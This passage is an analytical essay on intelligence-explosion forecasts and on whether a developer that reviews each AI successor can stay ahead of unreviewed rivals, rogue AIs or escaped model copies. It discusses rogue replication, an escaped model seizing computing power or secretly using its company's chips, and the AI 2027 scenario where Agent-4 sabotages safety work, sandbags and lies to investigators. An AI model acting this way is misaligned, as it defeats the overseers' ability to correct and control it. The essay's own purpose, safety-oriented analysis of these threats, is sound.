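Kokotajlo and Lifland got the multiplier of 5 by listing ways very fast coding would help. Coding would be about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a company could go 1.5 to 3 times faster by putting all its chips on the most important project at any moment, 1.2 to 2 times faster by running smaller experiments, and another 1.2 to 2 times faster by wasting less computing. More elaborate experiments would add a little. They reduced the total somewhat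 because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which gave 5.8, and then lowered that to 5.

The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high. They then estimated how much faster research would go if every researcher worked 30 times as fast. Each would have a thirtieth of the computing per hour of thought, and the researchers they polled expected to slow down when short of computing, so the gain was about sevenfold. Having thirty times as many researchers would multiply that by 3, and making all of them as good as the best would multiply it by 2.5. They made another reduction for blind spots and got 26. A survey of researchers about a similar scenario, adjusted similarly, gave 24, and they settled on 25.

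They were surprised that the last two methods agreed so closely, but both include the same factor of 2.5, which came from asking eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The survey in the last method had five participants and appears to be the one that Davidson and Houlden used, so the two groups' forecasts are less independent than they look.

The later multipliers have even less evidence behind them. The 250 comes from extending the researchers' views about the difference between average and excellent human colleagues to AI far above the human range, and the 2,000 comes from extending them further. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for how long the last step would take without AI is 2.4 years to a million years.

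Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls the scenario's final multiplier of about 2,500 colossal, because it would mean years of progress every day. It also criticizes the scenario for not listing the specific activities that make up AI research. Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether a fast AI would run into a step it can't speed up.

### The newer AI Futures forecasts

The group has since replaced this method. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts most weight on research taste, which is how well AI chooses experiments and learns from them. It tests whether better taste alone would make each doubling of the research multiplier quicker than the last. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's middle estimates, each takes 20% longer. The doublings get quicker in 38% of simulations, and in 17%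 they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*.

The new model also includes growth in computing power, which Davidson and Houlden leave out, so a loop that would fade on software progress alone can still reach superintelligence. Lifland's model gave a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of AI taking over all coding. He raised this to 30% because the model omits AI's help with designing and making chips, among other things.

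In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began using company revenue and coding uplift, as well as the length of the tasks AI can complete, to predict when coding will be fully automated. Coding uplift is how much faster engineers work with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 times, well below the 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported. He guessed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that AI will be able to replace all of a company's coders when uplift reaches 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The group's full model is more complicated but gives similar results.

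The update includes the time it takes to train a model with better algorithms, whereas the earlier version let a company benefit from them immediately. The added time makes the very fastest explosions less likely. One of the three forecasters also gave a 25% chance that an unforeseen step would make the climb from coding automation to top-expert AI take at least six months.

The group also said that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, so, like Davidson and Houlden's results, they fit the challenger better than the cautious developer. The group compared *AI 2027* with events since its publication and found that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. Most of the predictions it checked covered the period before full automation, so the comparison is much weaker evidence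 for the multipliers that come after.

### False precision

One reader told Davidson that the paper's detail and formality were out of proportion to the evidence. The paper estimates that improving on the brain's learning algorithm might give a factor of 3 to 30, but the reader saw nothing in it to rule out 300 or 3 million. Many readers who skim the results might take the charts and probabilities as a sign of strong evidence.

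Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions down lets other people vary them and see how the results change. He agreed that the ceiling estimate was especially speculative, since it came from asking people how large various gains might be. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast. When another reader suggested a higher ceiling, he raised the top of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 factors of ten. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points.

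Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar defense in a disclaimer they added in December 2025, saying that their forecast relies heavily on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to do anything else. In the *AI Futures Model*, the AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's inputs come from data. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast an intelligence explosion would go than on when one might begin.

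The group's dates have also moved a lot. Its 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. About three months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update called a change in one probability from 25% to 23% meaningless for an event with no precedent.

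The group is encouraged that its three methods of predicting when coding will be automated now give similar dates. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but they admit they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

The software ceiling is the weakest input, but at first it matters least to the gap between a reviewed and an unreviewed loop. In the middle case, removing it would shorten the challenger's first 20 doublings from 6.1 months to 5.5. The initial speed-up matters far more. A two-week review per doubling makes a cautious developer 1.3 times slower if the initial speed-up is 2, and 5.9 times slower if it is 32. Most of the evidence for that range is what a small number of researchers expected.

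## Computing power and other limits that review does not affect

The initial speed-up depends heavily on how long AI researchers wait for experiments and training runs, which take machine time no matter who designs them. If most of a round is spent waiting for these, skipping human review saves little time.

Suppose AI systems design experiments and write code almost instantly, the experiments and training take 30 days, and people need five days to review the successor. The cautious developer finishes a round in 35 days and the challenger in 30, so the challenger is only 1.17 times as fast. But if AI could get the same results from three days of experiments and training, the rounds would last eight days and three days, and the challenger would be 2.7 times as fast. The challenger's advantage from skipping review therefore depends on how far AI can shorten the experiments and training.

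### Waiting for results

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about ten weeks trying out new designs for AI models. It ran about 150 jobs and used about 2,400 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. On average, it used fewer than one and a half GPUs at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that a leading company would have the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a widely used GPU, in 2027. That many chips could supply 2,400 GPU-hours in about a second, but the project would have taken longer because the agent used the results to decide whether to keep or drop each idea. Some of the ten weeks may also have been spent waiting for chips, which the agent shared with other users.

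More chips help when an agent can use them to run several experiments at once. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, reports that an agent with one GPU stalls whenever an expensive experiment runs. The system runs experiments in parallel instead, and its results on a set of machine learning competitions improved consistently with more computing power.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that write whole research papers. Moving them to faster GPUs brought no consistent improvement, and the average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers concluded that poor experiment design limited the agents. Both results could be right, because competitions have a clear score to improve, while writing a paper requires deciding what is worth testing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested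 on open-ended questions also finished with money left over. As AI gets better at choosing experiments, the number of chips will probably matter more.

### Whether researchers can replace computing

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. Suppose the price of researchers doubles relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is 1, the company will use twice as much computing per researcher, and if it is 2, four times as much. If it is 0, the company won't change the mix at all, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing. Two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

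A common formula for research effort, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

effort = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C is computing power, L is research labor and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table shows how much research effort grows if AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same.

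| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a challenger could never do more than double its research effort without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that software progress could then explode only if each improvement made the next so much easier to find that even a fixed team of people would produce an explosion. They consider this condition fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion depends on whether r is above 1.

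The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their computing per employee between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper compared with wages. The data has 27 points, one for each company and year. With raw computing as the measure, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers and computing looked like strong substitutes. The second estimate is based on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to their company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

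The available data do not show which version is right, because the companies do not publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may measure different things, and an error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

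The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents a newer model, explicitly excludes bottlenecks from training and experiments.

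Tom Davidson argued in an April 2025 post that a shortage of computing probably would not prevent a software intelligence explosion. The simulation he built with Houlden assumes an elasticity of 1, so more researchers always help. An elasticity slightly below 1 would make little difference at first. An elasticity of 0.89 would cap research effort, but with equal weights the cap would be roughly 300 times today's effort. Computing would limit progress early only if the elasticity were well below 1, as in the version with large experiments.

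Kokotajlo and Lifland also reject the idea that the slowest step limits research speed. If an AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable, progress would triple even if each experiment took just as long. Among eight friends they surveyed, the median estimate was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best person would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only typical staff. Better choice of experiments alone would make it 3.25 times as fast.

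### Getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results. It used eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. The model being tested decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. At least two human experts tried each problem the same way. Everyone had one H100, 40 hours of computing and 120 hours in total. The score was the computing the best human needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing the model needed to reach it.

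Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the best human. Among leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models are therefore mostly reaching similar results sooner, which would shorten a round.

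If the 30 days of machine time in the earlier example shrank by a factor of 2.3, the challenger's round would last 13 days and the cautious developer's 18, making the challenger 1.4 times as fast instead of 1.17. Halving the remaining machine time would make it 1.8 times as fast. Better judgment about experiments could therefore remove much of the machine time and make review a larger share of the cautious developer's round.

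The reduction may be smaller in real AI development. The test problems needed only one GPU and usually took under ten minutes to score, whereas companies test ideas at far larger scale. Choosing better experiments also does not shorten the final training run. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions from 18 models contained a component new to the literature. The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from noise. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied, whereas the strongest experts did so at the start.

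Models can also waste less machine time. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested eight leading models on problems with known answers, using a simulated GPU that replayed recorded experiments. Only 52% of the GPU time went to work needed to reach the answer. Removing all the waste would have made the research at most 1.9 times as efficient, a gain a developer could make only once. The agents' text cost almost nothing compared with the GPU time, so it would make sense for the agents to think much longer before each experiment.

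An AI that could predict a result well enough would not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess, which repeats the previous score, and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The experiments were small, though, and the models could see the scores of earlier ones in the same project.

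### Work that has to happen in order

Doubling the chips lets a developer run twice as many experiments at once, but it doesn't make any of them finish sooner. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that economic models of AI research overlook this. He points out that two identical research teams could write the same paper, and the second copy would be worth almost nothing. He also gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

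Two things limit how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and only faster chips or better methods can shorten that sequence. The researchers also have to divide up the work without duplicating it, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code instantly, but Trammell expects this to be a one-time gain that raises the limit without removing it.

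Whether the loop explodes then depends partly on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

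Hardly anyone has measured the limit, so Trammell does not claim that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. He suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

In the slower cases, both developers would spend more of each round on steps that have to happen in order, and a review of fixed length would slow the cautious developer by a smaller proportion.

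### Data

New AI systems may also need data that neither people nor AI can produce quickly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the view of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, that AI research depends on many skills people learn from experience, such as running huge computing clusters, and that much of the data for teaching them doesn't exist. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

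Davidson thinks AI will learn to use data much more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that this is possible. An AI that had learned to master many kinds of computer work could apply the same learning method elsewhere with little real-world data. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on data, and he expects money to solve much of the problem.

A shortage of data may limit broad capabilities more than the narrow ones that drive AI self-improvement, because AI can write and check its own practice problems in coding and mathematics. But there are shortages even in AI research. Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments for AI developers, and some of his tasks need experts at attacking AI systems. Transformer quotes him as saying there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

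A shortage of such people would slow both developers, but not equally. The cautious developer also needs them to test each successor, so it must divide its experts between review and building training data. A reckless company could use all of its experts to build data. A rogue AI would probably have the most trouble hiring them.

### How much speed a challenger loses with fewer chips

These limits apply to any developer, but a challenger may also have far fewer chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 0.6 times their present speed, and answers ranged from 0.2 times to no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a lower figure, 0.4 times, for researchers at leading companies, who use more computing power, and used it in the forecast behind *AI 2027*.

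A challenger in a fully automated loop would lose more than this. The survey asked about human researchers, who don't need chips to think, but AI researchers do. A developer with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, cutting experiments to a tenth halves the pace of progress, and cutting researchers to a tenth as well reduces it to a quarter of the original pace.

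In the example with 30 days of machine time, such a challenger would need about 120 days to match the cautious developer's progress in 35. Skipping review saves it five days, but its shortage of chips adds 90.

A shortage of chips matters less if the loop is fast and review takes up most of each round. The next table shows how many chips a challenger without review would need to move as fast as the cautious developer, if their software is equally good. It uses the same equation and the earlier case of a 14-day review each time the software doubles.

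| Initial speed-up | Days per doubling for the cautious developer | Chips the challenger needs, as a share of the cautious developer's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 64% |
| 8 | 25 | 26% |
| 32 | 17 | 5% |

These shares depend on an elasticity of 1. If large experiments are a bottleneck that AI researchers cannot get around, the challenger would probably need more chips. Having fewer chips would most directly slow its final training runs. A run that takes the cautious developer 30 days would take 300 days on a tenth of the chips, unless the challenger trained a smaller model.

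Some improvements may also be worth less to a developer that trains smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that the efficiency of the first stage of training has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. This may be because researchers concentrated on methods for large models while computing power was growing quickly. A challenger with few chips would have reason to look for methods that suit small models.

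### How many chips a challenger could get

A rogue AI would have the most trouble getting computing power. In 2024 METR analyzed what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents escape human control, copy themselves, obtain money and use it to get more computing. It found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large, though the agents of the time were not capable of this. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face's systems, which makes part of the threat more realistic.

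But a rogue needs far more chips to do competitive AI research than to survive. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a company with 10 million H100s could run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher on 5% of them. A rogue that had 10,000 H100s and divided them the same way could run 200 copies. By Davidson and Houlden's equation, its research would be about 60 times slower than the company's. The equation may be unreliable for such small shares, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were reluctant to extrapolate their survey beyond a thirtyfold cut in computing. Still, the estimated gap is about ten times the largest advantage from skipping review that appears in the table of initial speed-ups.

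The rogue would also have trouble growing. The more chips it used, the easier it would be to detect and shut down. Preventing every crime that could bring it money might be impossible, but cloud companies and chip sellers could make it much harder to spend the money on computing, and they would probably become more careful once they knew about the threat. A rogue might survive this and still never hold a large share of the world's chips. A system that stayed inside an AI company and secretly used its chips would have access to many more, but only until the staff noticed.

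A reckless company or state could do much better. By the same equation, a rival using the Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, would progress at about a fifth of the larger site's speed. That would be too slow to keep up with a reviewed loop if the initial speed-up were 8, but slightly faster than the reviewed loop if the initial speed-up were 32. A state could also combine several sites. A rival among the leading American companies might have as many chips as the cautious developer, and would then get the full speed advantage from skipping review.

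Smaller companies can also partly make up for having fewer chips by training on a stronger model's answers. Transformer reports that this can multiply a company's effective computing power severalfold, and that Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it illicitly. A cautious developer could limit this by restricting access to its best models, but would lose some sales.

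Over a longer period, a challenger also has to keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the cautious developer's supply grew at that rate, a challenger that started with 26% as many chips and added none would have about 8% as many a year later.

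## When an unreviewed challenger closes a lead

A cautious developer with more chips than its rival may be able to review every round and stay in front. If it can't, how long its lead lasts depends on how far ahead it starts, how fast each developer moves and how much the challenger can copy.

### A lead in months and a lead in doublings

Suppose two developers have the same chips, neither reviews anything, and the follower repeats each of the leader's steps 100 days later. In the earlier example with r at 1.3, the first doubling takes 100 days and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before.

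| Days since the leader started | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 600 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |

The follower stays 100 days behind. On day 100 the leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's, and on day 600 about 37 times as efficient. If r is 0.7, the efficiency gap instead shrinks from one doubling to about 0.3 of a doubling by day 1,000, although the follower is still 100 days behind.

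*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a race like this between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's AI makes its research 25 times as fast as people could manage alone, so two months of its work equals about four years of unaided research. A month later its research is 50 times as fast, and two months equals more than eight years.

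The lead in doublings determines how much better the leader's AI is, for example at defending the company's computers, and the lead in months determines how long the leader can spend on review before the challenger catches up.

### How long the challenger takes to catch up

Suppose the leader is N doublings ahead. The challenger needs d_C months for each doubling and the leader needs d_L, so in one month the challenger completes 1/d_C doublings and the leader completes 1/d_L. The lead shrinks by the difference each month, and the challenger catches up after

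t = N / (1/d_C − 1/d_L)

months. If the challenger needs at least as long per doubling as the leader, it never catches up. In the opening example, the lead was three doublings and the developers needed eight and twelve weeks for each one, so the formula gives the same 72 weeks.

The formula is a simplification that does not come from any published model. It treats both speeds as constant, although the leader is always working on later improvements than the challenger. This assumption is accurate only if r is exactly 1.

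The next table uses the middle case from the simulations, in which software doubles every 0.375 months without review and every 0.835 months with a 14-day review. The leader starts ten doublings ahead. By Davidson and Houlden's measure, this lead is as useful for research as having about 1,000 times as many copies of the challenger's AI.

| Challenger | Months per doubling | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
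| Same chips as the leader | 0.375 | 7 months |
| Ten times fewer chips, 40% slower | 0.625 | 25 months |
| Half the speed | 0.75 | 6 years |
| 100 times fewer chips | 1.04 | never |

The last challenger falls behind by another quarter of a doubling every month. The two in the middle differ only a little in speed, but one takes about three times as long as the other to close the lead. When the two developers move at nearly the same pace, a small error in either speed changes the estimated time to catch up by years. The challenger keeps pace with the leader at 45% of the speed it would have with equal chips.

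The rows with fewer chips probably overstate the challenger's speed. The 40% figure comes from the survey in which human researchers imagined having a tenth of their computing power, and the last row applies it twice. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives an equation by which a developer with a tenth of the chips moves at a quarter of the speed, because it also runs fewer AI researchers. That developer would take 1.5 months per doubling and never catch up. To be only 40% slower, it would need about 43% of the leader's chips. *AI 2027* assumes an even larger slowdown, in which a site with 5% of the computing power does research about 5% as fast.

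### Changing the length of the review

When both developers have the same chips, they need the same research time for any given doubling, but the leader also has to wait for its reviews. The challenger therefore catches up once the leader's reviews add up to the time the challenger needs to repeat the leader's head start. Repeating a head start of ten doublings takes the challenger 3.75 months, so it catches up after about eight two-week reviews.

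| Review per doubling | Catch-up time with equal chips | Catch-up time for a challenger that is 40% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.9 years | never |
| 7 days | 10 months | never |
| 14 days | 7 months | 25 months |
| 28 days | 5 months | 12 months |

Against a challenger with equal chips, only very short reviews keep the lead for long. Cutting the review from two weeks to one makes the lead last three months longer. Doubling it to four weeks shortens the lead by less than two months, and even if the leader stopped work, the challenger would still need 3.75 months to catch up.

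The length of the review matters much more when the challenger is slower. With a one-week review, the leader needs 0.605 months per doubling and the challenger needs 0.625, so the leader barely stays ahead. With a two-week review, the leader loses its lead in about two years.

### Stronger and weaker loops

If r is not 1, the challenger may need more or less than 3.75 months to repeat the leader's ten doublings. The next table uses the same simulation, with equal chips, a 14-day review and a software ceiling 88 doublings above the challenger's starting point.

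| Starting r | Time for the challenger to repeat ten doublings | Reviews the lead pays for | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8.1 months | 18 | about 30 years |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | 7 | 5 months |
| 2.4 | 2.3 months | 5 | 3 months |

The 30 years in the top row overstate the cautious developer's safety. Its lead falls to about two doublings after one year and to a fifth of a doubling after five, because each new improvement takes the cautious developer far longer than the earlier ones take the challenger. The challenger then takes decades to close the last small gap, because skipping a two-week review saves little time when a doubling takes years. With a weak loop, the reviews cause very little of the loss, since most of the lead would disappear even without them.

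With a strong loop, the challenger catches up in three months and then quickly pulls ahead. The first sign of a high r might be that the last few doublings took less time than expected, and the leader would then have only weeks to react. A developer would have to decide in advance how to respond.

### When software stops improving

Near the software ceiling, both developers have almost the same software, so the one with more chips has the more capable AI. If the cautious developer has four times as many chips as the challenger, it ends up with four times the effective compute, a lead of two doublings that the challenger can't close by skipping review.

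A fast self-improvement loop could exhaust a field of research quickly. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field that human scientists would exhaust after five to ten more years of work. AI that worked 100 times as fast would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. If the cautious developer took twice as long, it would be behind for about a month at most, which might be long enough for the challenger to do serious damage.

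Burtsev adds that a developer can have the software for a more capable system without enough hardware to run it. In one set of simulations, superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective compute as AGI. If the infrastructure can supply eight times what AGI needs when AGI arrives, hardware never slows progress. If it can supply only twice what AGI needs, superintelligence takes longer to reach, and if it can supply only three-quarters, AGI itself arrives late. These numbers are invented, but a challenger with few chips would run into such a limit sooner than the leader.

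In Burtsev's model, a new design or training method can also raise the ceiling on what software can do, which immediately strengthens the loop. Progress could then come in several bursts separated by slow periods. A leader that had used a slow period to catch up on its reviews would be level with its rival when the next burst began, and would then start to lose ground again.

### How far behind a challenger starts

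When both speeds are constant, as in the formula, catch-up time is proportional to the lead. Ten doublings is a large lead by present standards, so the estimates below use smaller leads and the same speeds.

An escaped copy of the leader's model starts almost level with the leader. Suppose it is one round behind a successor that has just passed its review, and each round doubles software efficiency. With as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in about three weeks. If the successor escaped during the review, it would start a round ahead of any system the leader allowed to do research.

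But an escaped copy would probably have few chips. Under Davidson and Houlden's equation, a copy with a thousandth of the leader's supply would complete about a quarter of a doubling in six months, while the leader would complete about seven doublings, even with reviews. A rogue copy that starts level with the leader is therefore most dangerous if it can take over a large data center soon after it escapes.

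Open-weight models give the best measure of how far behind a public starting point is. Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch found the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient because it allows for statistical uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

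The capability gap was eight points on Epoch's index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also shows why one number is not enough to describe the gap. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the closed GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher.

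Converting the gap into doublings takes some guesswork. If software doubles every three months, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a four-month gap is about 1.3 doublings. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a doubling of training efficiency adds four and a half index points. By that estimate, the eight-point gap would be 1.8 doublings of efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden would count as about 3.6 doublings of software. Some of the gap must come from the larger training runs at closed companies, so 3.6 is probably too high.

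| Lead in doublings | Catch-up time with equal chips | Catch-up time for a challenger that is 40% slower | Two-week reviews the lead pays for with equal chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4 weeks | 3 months | 1 |
| 3.6 | 2.5 months | 9 months | 3 |

If AI research became fully automated with today's four-month gap, a cautious developer in the lead could carry out one to three reviews before a rival with the same chips caught up. The rival would also have automated research, so it could repeat four months of today's progress in about two weeks.

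The true gap is probably larger than the public scores suggest. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares public and private benchmarks, concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It notes that some private tests may have run the open models through outside services that made them perform worse. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, which they would use for research.

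The gap also differs between skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October 2026. It could still turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. A rogue built on an open model might therefore be able to steal computing power even if it were too far behind to compete at AI research.

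### What a challenger learns from the leader

Open-model developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined. These developers would probably have fallen further and further behind if they had relied only on their own research, but they can also copy methods, train on stronger models' answers and hire good researchers.

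Observers disagree about how long this can continue. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and says that a single figure doesn't show which abilities they have and lack. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed with recent open models, and say that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. In *AI 2027*, clever human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips once AI does all the research on both sides. A gap that has stayed at a few months while people did most of the work could therefore grow after automation.

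Copying limits how far a challenger can fall behind. Suppose the challenger can use each of the leader's methods four months after the leader finds it. With a 14-day review, the leader completes about 4.8 doublings in those four months, so the challenger is never more than about 4.8 doublings behind, however slow its own research is. This assumes the methods work just as well on the challenger's smaller supply of chips. If the leader stopped all leaks, a challenger with too few chips would fall behind without limit.

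Stealing a finished model closes the gap once. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal a model from OpenBrain and must choose between the current one and a later, better one. When progress is accelerating, waiting is better, because a later model contains more doublings that the thief cannot make for itself. China steals the second model, Agent-2, and a spy passes on some of OpenBrain's methods. DeepCent still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as many chips.

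Burtsev models laboratories that learn from one another all the time. Each laboratory has its own reproduction number, and each pair has a number for how much one laboratory's improvements help the other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, so neither could sustain a self-amplifying loop alone. If each also passes on gains worth 0.3 to the other, the pair together has a reproduction number of 1.1, and improvements grow as they pass back and forth.

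Burtsev compares three such networks. The times in the table are for the first laboratory to reach each level.

| Network | Research effort | Delay before a gain feeds back | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open laboratories that share a lot | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Rival blocs with uneven leaks between them | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

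The rival blocs work hardest and so reach AGI first, but the open laboratories share so much that they reach superintelligence first. Among the closed laboratories, small differences add up over successive cycles and the leader slowly pulls away.

By contrast, learning between a cautious developer and a secretive challenger would mostly go one way. In the example with two laboratories, if only one learns from the other, the pair's reproduction number stays at 0.8, so publishing would not start a self-amplifying loop between them. But if the leader's own loop were strong enough to amplify itself, the challenger's improvements would eventually grow at the same rate as the leader's, even if the challenger's own loop were too weak to amplify itself.

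Burtsev's scenarios use only illustrative values, and none of the laboratories in them stops for review. The scenarios are better evidence that sharing can speed up a whole field than of who would overtake whom.

### The slowdown in AI 2027

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leader slows down to check its AI and still comes out ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which the race continues, the outcome they found most plausible. They then went back to the same point and wrote what they thought would be most likely to leave people in control. The cautious side's success was therefore a starting assumption, and a story can't show that it would happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

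The story splits in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research, and an older model finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging AI safety work. For example, adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety tasks, as if it had been trying to do them badly. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

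OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Its researchers then question frozen copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They go back to older models and build a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can follow its thinking. Safer-1, trained in October, makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 in September. The investigation and replacement use up OpenBrain's two-month lead, and by December the two companies' AI systems are about equally capable.

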